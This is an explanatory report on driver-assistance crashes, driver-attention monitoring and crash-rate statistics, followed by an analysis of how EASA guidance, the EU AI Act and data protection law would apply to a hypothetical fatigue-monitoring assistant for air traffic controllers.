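Investigators recreated the driver's position in an identical car and asked a test driver to look at a phone held there. The software consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera measured the direction of her gaze correctly, but it faced her from the steering column and so could not detect what lay between her eyes and the road. She was also impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse, but the system was not designed to detect impairment or drowsiness.

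The drivers' attention mattered so much because the cars were poor at detecting stationary vehicles. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control ignores any vehicle that its sensors have not detected moving. Ford chose this to prevent sudden braking for signs and bridges, and Uber had a similar reason for its one-second delay. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit. Automatic emergency braking was switched on in both cars, but it activated only if the combined camera and radar data reached the highest of six confidence levels. In Philadelphia, the software identified a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest confidence level.

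At motorway speed, the driver was therefore the main safeguard against hitting a stationary car, with the camera as the main safeguard against driver inattention. The manual contained an instruction to keep eyes on the road, and the NTSB put the drivers' failure to respond first among the causes of both crashes. But the board also found that Ford's monitor did not effectively prevent distraction. It criticised Ford for letting drivers turn off emergency braking while BlueCruise was on, and for not requiring them to use the car's speed-limit system, which itself allowed up to 20 mph over the limit. According to CBT News, the board concluded that the crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise.

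### What studies of drivers found

Several studies summarised by the NTSB suggest that these drivers were not unusual. In a 2025 study by Mueller and others, drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel got a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. That is often enough for responding to become a habit that needs little thought. Another 2025 study, by Reagan and others, found that drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with a newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with an older one from the same maker. Better automation therefore made supervision worse, which is consistent with Bainbridge's argument about process plants.

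Systems that let the driver share the steering follow the lane less precisely but keep drivers more engaged, according to a 2024 study by Fuchs and others. The driver can feel the imprecision and so has a reason to keep steering. Hands-free systems lack this benefit because it depends on the driver's hands being on the wheel.

Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied whether drivers adjust automation to suit their own state. They put 29 people in a driving simulator with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows for the car ahead but leaves the steering to the driver. Participants could switch the system on or off at will. Each drove the same route six times, for about eight minutes each time, in three levels of traffic, the heaviest with roadworks. In half of the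 drives, they also had to add two-digit numbers aloud.

Distraction had no detectable effect on use of the system (p = 0.947), although participants said they switched it on to help them cope with the sums. They used it for about 52% of the driving time in the lightest traffic and about 42% in the heaviest, a significant difference. This resembles Sinaiko's observation that people overrode the computer more often when their load was heavy. The results give designers a reason not to rely on distracted drivers to choose the right level of help, although the experiment didn't test whether a car would choose better.

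Cruise control kept the car steadier in its lane, especially in the two lighter levels of traffic. Its effect on speeding depended on whether the researchers allowed a tolerance above the limit, because the system often drifted slightly above the set speed. In light traffic without distraction, drivers stayed strictly within the limit 92% of the time without the system and 39% with it. With a tolerance of 5%, the figures were 96% and 98%. In the simulator, pressing the brake while cruise control was engaged neither slowed the car nor switched the system off, which limits how far the results apply to real cars.

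Better warnings might help people notice hazards sooner. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to watch simulations of a self-driving car and a drone as up to three other vehicles converged on them. Participants had camera views, a vest that vibrated on the side the danger came from, or both. They then rated their own situation awareness and workload.

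People monitoring the drone, which could also face danger from above or below, had lower awareness and higher workload. The vest raised overall awareness even when the screens were off. In the drone task, the average score was 21.5 with vibration alone and 16.0 with the camera views alone. Workload did not differ significantly between the displays, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference.

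These scores are the participants' own ratings, which earlier research links more closely to confidence than to accurate knowledge. A sound announced each hazard, participants had no time limit, and none of them had to take control. The simulation also always supplied the hazard's location. In the Philadelphia crash, a vibrating seat connected to the car's sensors could not have warned the driver until less than half a second before the impact.

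Neither experiment measured an emergency takeover. Halin and colleagues cite earlier work on cars that ask the driver to take over. That work found that traffic density affects how fast and how well drivers take over, but fog made no significant difference. Drivers in the Ford crashes got no such request, so they would have had to notice both the hazard and the car's failure to respond to it.

### Why crash rates are hard to compare

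Manufacturers can report very high mileages. Dnistran, in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, reports that drivers covered that distance within five years of the system's introduction. The figure shows heavy use, but assessing safety would also require the number of crashes over those miles and the crash rate in similar driving.

Drivers mostly use partial automation on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. In the invented example below, automation makes driving 20% more dangerous on every type of road, yet the overall crash rate with automation is about half the rate without it.

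| Automation | Share of miles on motorways | Crashes per million motorway miles | Crashes per million other miles | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 30% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| On | 90% | 1.2 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

Comparing only motorway miles would remove this error but not all the others. Drivers may switch the automation off in rain or near roadworks, so the hardest miles count as manual driving. Halin's participants did something similar when traffic became complex. Cars with automation also tend to be newer, with better brakes and crash protection, and their owners may differ from other drivers in age or income.

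The crash counts are just as uncertain. Tesla learns of crashes mainly from data its cars send, and mostly when airbags or similar devices have deployed. According to NHTSA, only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. Comparing Tesla's count with all police-reported crashes would therefore make Autopilot look more than five times as safe even if it had no effect on safety. Tesla's own figures avoid this error when they count airbag deployments both with and without Autopilot, but they still compare driving on different roads.

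Other carmakers may miss even serious crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterward from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month afterward from the NTSB. A carmaker that collects less data can therefore look safer. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the partial-automation crashes that carmakers reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, and the NTSB thinks the difference between Tesla and other carmakers probably reflects, in part, how well companies detect crashes.

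Crash counts also depend on which crashes are classified as involving automation. In the emergency-vehicle crashes, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average, according to Fortune, so a count limited to cars still under automatic control at impact would miss many of them. A broader count could wrongly include crashes in which the driver had overridden the system. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a crash into a house in Texas in which the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. NHTSA set aside 377 of the 956 crashes it reviewed because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or relevant, or the evidence was inconclusive.

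Insurance claims avoid some of these problems, because owners file them whether or not the manufacturer knows about the crash. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of Nissan and BMW cars that found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond the benefit of simpler features such as automatic emergency braking. But claims data usually show only whether a car has a system, not whether the system was on. If drivers used it on trips that account for a tenth of all crashes, and it prevented half of those, total claims would fall by only 5%. The studies are therefore evidence against a large benefit, but they cannot rule out a small one.

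### Rules and ratings

The European Union has required new car models since 2024, and all new cars since July 2026, to have a system that warns distracted drivers. The system must monitor the driver's gaze during manual driving and partial automation. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets stricter criteria for its top ratings. The NTSB compares the current version of those criteria, published in October 2025, with the monitor in the two Fords.

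| | 2022 Ford Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | warning after 5 seconds | warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | not counted together | detected at 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | not detected | must be detected |

These criteria address both failures. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 seconds, longer than the 10-second limit, although a two-second look at the road during that time would have restarted the count. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 2.9 seconds and back for 2.0 could still spend 59% of the time not watching the road without getting a warning. Unlike the American ratings, Euro NCAP also tests how cruise control responds to stationary vehicles, at speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph).

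The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitors. The IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports rate partial automation, but carmakers don't have to meet either set of criteria. The IIHS tests include a driver holding a phone-shaped object and attempts to fool the steering-wheel sensor. Both organisations rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems, although they sometimes disagree about the same car.

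NHTSA has studied driver monitoring for years and told the NTSB in July 2025 that it had enough expertise to write a standard by itself. It has missed Congress's deadline for requiring technology that detects impaired drivers. Such technology might have made a difference in the Philadelphia crash. In 2025 NHTSA also dropped a plan to consider requiring crash recorders to store data about partial automation. European recorders must already store the state of a car's safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

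In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require both the recording and better driver monitors in new cars with partial automation. The monitors would have to add up short looks away and tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it. The NTSB also recommended the better monitors directly to Ford, but it cannot compel either NHTSA or Ford to act.

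## What European rules require of operator monitoring and human oversight

European law requires new cars to warn distracted drivers. No similar rule requires monitoring of air traffic controllers, but a company that wanted to sell a monitoring system for them would have to comply with aviation rules, the EU's AI Act and data protection law. Suppose a company offers European control centres software that uses a headset and a camera to estimate a controller's fatigue once a minute. If the estimate stays high, the software takes over routine tasks such as transponder codes and handovers, then returns them when the estimate falls. The controller sees each change and has a few seconds to veto it.

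### Cooperation or collaboration

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper offers guidance to companies seeking approval but is not legally binding. It starts from the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens and classifies systems by how much authority the user keeps. The last column applies the levels to variants of the fatigue assistant.

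| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Variant of the fatigue assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | supports gathering or analysing information | full | shows a fatigue reading |
| 1B | supports a decision | full | suggests which tasks to hand over |
| 2A | acts automatically under the user's direction | full | carries out a fixed set of tasks once she agrees |
| 2B | decides and acts under the user's supervision | partial | moves tasks by itself as her state changes |
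| 3A | decides and acts, and the user can override it after an alert | limited | runs the sector and calls her when an alarm sounds |
| 3B | decides and acts without a user | none | replaces her |

EASA calls Level 2A cooperation and Level 2B collaboration. At both levels, designers decide in advance which tasks the system may take on. In cooperation, they also decide the pattern in which it takes them on. In collaboration, the controller and the system can "readjust strategies and task allocation in real time".

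The fatigue assistant is hard to classify. Its designers set the threshold in advance, which suggests cooperation, and EASA's example of a fixed range of tasks includes a system that does different work in climb and in cruise. But a controller can't tell from the roster when she will cross the threshold, and the assistant acts without her approval. EASA tells companies to assume the higher level when in doubt, so the assistant belongs in Level 2B. It would still lack much of what EASA expects of a collaborator, such as a shared picture of the situation. Veyrié and colleagues discuss CODA in relation to Level 2B but say it should not be seen as a mature 2B system.

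The level also stays the same throughout operation and reflects the system's highest capability. An assistant capable of operating at level 2B is therefore classified as 2B even if it only makes recommendations on 99 nights out of 100.

A company might try to get a lower level by splitting the product. The classification leaves out subsystems that don't use machine learning, so the company could estimate fatigue with machine learning but move the tasks with ordinary code. It could then argue that the learned part only analyses information, which is Level 1A. EASA's instruction to consider the full capability of the whole system weighs against that argument. The level helps determine which objectives apply and how strictly. For example, EASA expects stronger measures against loss of skill at 2B than at 2A.

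### Operating conditions and evidence

The company has to describe who will use the assistant, for which tasks, and what happens when it works badly. It also has to define the operational domain, the range of conditions the system is built for. For the fatigue assistant, this might include the number of aircraft, the lighting in the room, the hour of the shift, and whether the controller wears glasses. Limits can depend on each other, so the company might allow 20 aircraft by day but only 12 at night.

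The assistant then has to detect when it is outside these conditions, and stay safe there. Counting aircraft is easy, but recognising that a new controller's brain signals are unlike any in the training data is much harder. EASA acknowledges a similar difficulty with camera images. EASA distinguishes uncertainty caused by missing knowledge, which more training data can reduce, from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise. Recordings from more controllers would help with unfamiliar brain signals but wouldn't remove the noise from a loose electrode.

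EASA's guidance covers only models that are frozen when the agency approves them. This is a problem for models that use brain signals, which change from day to day. Setting a frequency band for each controller might count as an adjustment, but recalculating the weights before every shift would produce a model that EASA had never assessed. A company could freeze the model and accept lower accuracy, or retrain it and fall outside the guidance.

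EASA also limits how much can depend on machine learning. Engineers give air traffic software an assurance level from 1, the most demanding, to 4, according to the harm a failure could do. For now, EASA will accept models trained on labelled examples only at levels 3 and 4, and models trained without labels only at level 4. If a centre raised the number of aircraft per sector because it had the assistant, a failure of the assistant would do more harm, so it could need a level that EASA does not yet accept.

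If the safety assessment is quantitative, the company must give a cautious estimate of how often each type of failure occurs. If it combines a headset and a camera to improve reliability, it should also test the optimistic assumption that their errors are unrelated.

Once the assistant is in use, the company must record data that show whether the assistant's design assumptions still hold. It must decide beforehand what to measure, which target values and alarm thresholds to use, and how often to check them. If the assistant flagged 5% of night-shift minutes in trials but flags 12% in service, the controllers may be more tired than expected, or the monitor may have drifted. The company can't tell which from the recorded scores alone. It also needs a separate measure of fatigue, such as a short reaction test during breaks. Even that test could mislead, since Bosch's train drivers reacted faster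 when they felt sleepier.

### Oversight by a tired controller

At Level 2, the controller must be able to intervene in every action and remains accountable. But the fatigue assistant acts when it has classified her as tired. If that classification is correct, she is in a poor state to supervise the assistant or veto its actions.

A supervisor could approve the changes instead. EASA's guidance allows this because it lets a company name several users with different roles. The supervisor would need to be awake, near the desk and free to review the changes, and the system would have to share information about the controller's fatigue with the supervisor.

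EASA also wants the company to ensure that the system "bears no risk of creating overreliance". It defines overreliance as reliance that leaves users unable to perform oversight. This definition is more practical than the literal wording, which no useful assistant could meet because even experts become complacent. Tests must verify that users can still perform oversight. For the fatigue assistant, testers could insert wrong reassignments at the end of a night shift and count how many the controllers catch.

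Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. Gaube and colleagues describe this duty as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. They argue that oversight requires people who have been explicitly given the job and trained for it, and they warn that overseers can introduce errors of their own.

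Two of these requirements would be easy to meet on paper. A page in the manual can make controllers aware of automation bias, but instructions do not prevent it. A stop button is easy to build, but pressing it does not leave the sector in a safe state if doing so returns ten half-finished tasks to a tired controller.

### How the AI Act reaches a control centre

Most of the Act's high-risk requirements apply to aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law to require the European Commission to take them into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. This is a looser duty than compliance, so what Article 14 means in practice for a control room will depend largely on EASA's work.

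The Act might also apply directly to the fatigue assistant. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that assign tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor their performance. It is debatable whether temporary fatigue is a behaviour, a trait or neither. If the assistant fell into this category, the employer would have to inform the controllers and their representatives before using it.

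The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. As passed, its duties for high-risk AI were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, including worker management, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company should therefore check the current text before relying on the original dates.

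EASA started its own rulemaking in June 2024, partly to respond to the Act's high-risk requirements, according to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications that should maintain the current level of safety and could later extend to all of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls it the first comprehensive attempt at a regulatory framework for AI across all aviation sectors.

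The 2025 proposal is generic. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build the framework into the rules for each field of aviation. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled a consultation on the fields named in Article 108 for the first quarter of that year. But at the end of May, EASA's public list of proposals, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, showed only one from 2026, on aerodromes.

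On 3 June the agency instead released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which works with explicit logic). In a September paper for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur, EASA (2026) listed this draft and the 2025 proposal among its recent work but did not mention a second proposal.

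Under the plan, final decisions on the generic specifications are due in 2027, and work on some fields runs into 2028. Until then, no binding aviation rules written for AI would apply to a control centre that bought the fatigue assistant, but the centre would still have to carry out the safety assessment that EU law requires for any change to an air traffic control system.

In the September paper, EASA writes that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests one question for authorities that goes beyond documentation, which is whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The American reforms after the 737 MAX crashes raise a similar question about pilots' response times.

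### Fatigue, stress and the ban on inferring emotions

The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble lists happiness, anger and shame as examples of emotions but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and it mentions systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The same reasoning should cover controllers. A monitor that detects only fatigue is therefore outside the ban and doesn't need an exception.

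The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 keep this distinction and read the exception narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot cite safety to justify looking for signs of theft. The exception also does not cover general monitoring of stress at work or systems that look for burnout or depression. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but a company that ignored them would take a considerable risk.

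The line is hard to apply to real monitors. CODA's index, for instance, mixes fatigue with stress and vigilance. A stress reading used only to trigger help during a traffic peak has a plausible safety purpose, but a weekly chart of each controller's stress looks like the general monitoring that the guidelines rule out. Vigilance is also hard to classify, because Di Flumeri's system may have partly learned to recognise boredom, which is closer to an emotion than to a physical state.

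The company's simplest option would be to leave stress out of the monitor, train it on sleep-deprived people, and promise in the contract that nobody will use the signals for anything else.

### Who sees the fatigue score

The case for monitoring is that people judge their own condition poorly, as the controllers in Zurich and Washington did. Tired people may not notice their fatigue until others do, and monitoring doesn't require anyone to admit a weakness to a manager.

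The consequences of an alarm are more contentious. Under EU licensing rules, controllers must not work when they doubt that they can do so safely, and must tell their employer. The employer may also declare a controller temporarily unable to work if it becomes aware of any such doubt. Once a manager can see a high fatigue score, it is hard to claim there was no doubt, so a tool for moving transponder codes would also become a test of fitness for duty.

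A monitor that judges whether a controller is fit for work has to be much more accurate than one that only triggers routine help. If it wrongly flags a rested controller on only 1% of shifts, she can expect two false flags over a year of 200 shifts, and her chance of having none is about 13%. A false flag would do little harm if it only reassigned a few tasks, but two warnings a year in her personnel file could affect her career.

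Aviation workers' concerns about AI go beyond fatigue monitors. According to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*, around two-thirds of the professionals EASA surveyed expressed reservations, and the risks they named included privacy, data protection and liability. In a closely related dispute, pilots' unions have for years opposed cockpit cameras, which accident investigators want, because they fear that employers, courts or the media will get the recordings. Controllers' organisations have raised similar objections to recording background conversation in control rooms.

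Brain and heart signals are more sensitive than a video of someone's hands because they can reveal an illness the controller doesn't know she has. EU data protection law gives health data special protection, and an employee's consent counts for little when she might lose her job for refusing. EASA requires companies to comply with that law and to tell users if the system records personal data. The disclosure requirement protects controllers from secret recording, but it doesn't specify whether employers can use the data in a disciplinary hearing.

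Automatic monitoring could discourage honest reporting, which would itself be a safety problem. EU law protects people who report aviation incidents from punishment by their employer, except in cases such as gross negligence. A score recorded automatically is not a report, so the protection may not extend to it. A controller who feels tired but has a normal score may fear that nobody will believe her, and one who kept working despite a high score may keep quiet about a mistake. The centre would then lose information that a headset cannot supply, such as that the new roster leaves five hours for sleep.

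Flight data offer a model for a compromise. European airlines must analyse recordings from their larger aircraft to find risks, and the rules require these programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the people who supplied the data. Similar limits for the fatigue assistant could look like this:

- The headset's raw signals stay at the desk, and the software deletes them after the shift.
- The supervisor sees a request for a break or a second controller, without a score.
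- Managers get only group figures, for planning rosters.
- Nobody may use the data for discipline, pay or licensing.

Some controllers might accept this, since those who advised the CODA project were themselves in favour of alerting a supervisor.

However, deleting the signals conflicts with monitoring in service, because if the centre keeps no recordings, nobody can find out later why the monitor missed a controller who fell asleep. An independent body could hold coded recordings for a limited time and release them only to engineers checking the monitor and to accident investigators. Even then, a promise by the employer would not bind a criminal court that ordered their release.

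### Evidence or paperwork for the six assumptions

The 2024 guidance requires more than descriptions. EASA includes defining and validating assumptions among the steps of a safety assessment. But the company identifies the assumptions itself, and it can validate only those it has recognised. The table shows how the fatigue assistant would fare under the guidance's safety and ethics objectives.

| Assumption | Evidence the company must provide | What it could leave untested |
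|---|---|---|
| Measurement | error rates, and detection of unfamiliar data | accuracy on new controllers, if it limits use to those in its trials |
| Prediction | validation, if the company lists the assumption | whether a high score precedes missed conflicts |
| Relief | user involvement in design and validation | whether the changes help more than fixed assistance |
| Automation | tests of the learned software's performance and robustness | rare situations outside the test data |
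| Independence | checks that separate components fail separately | whether taking tasks away changes the fatigue score |
| Fallback | scenarios with degraded operation, and tests of oversight | whether a tired controller can take everything back at the peak |

The requirements are strongest for measurement and automation, which engineers can test largely without a control room. They are weaker for prediction and relief, where a company could meet the objectives with an accurate fatigue detector that does not improve safety. Taking work away from a drowsy controller could even keep her fatigue score high, which would keep the assistant switched on. EASA's checks for independent failures would not detect this loop, because every component would be working properly.

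An authority could close much of this gap by asking for two experiments. The first would compare controllers' night shifts with the assistant, with the same help always on, and with help that came at random times. In the second, the assistant would fail without warning at the busiest point of the shift. If 20 controllers each faced three such failures and handled all 60 safely, the true rate of mishandled failures could still be as high as one in 20, so the authority would also have to decide how often the assistant may fail.
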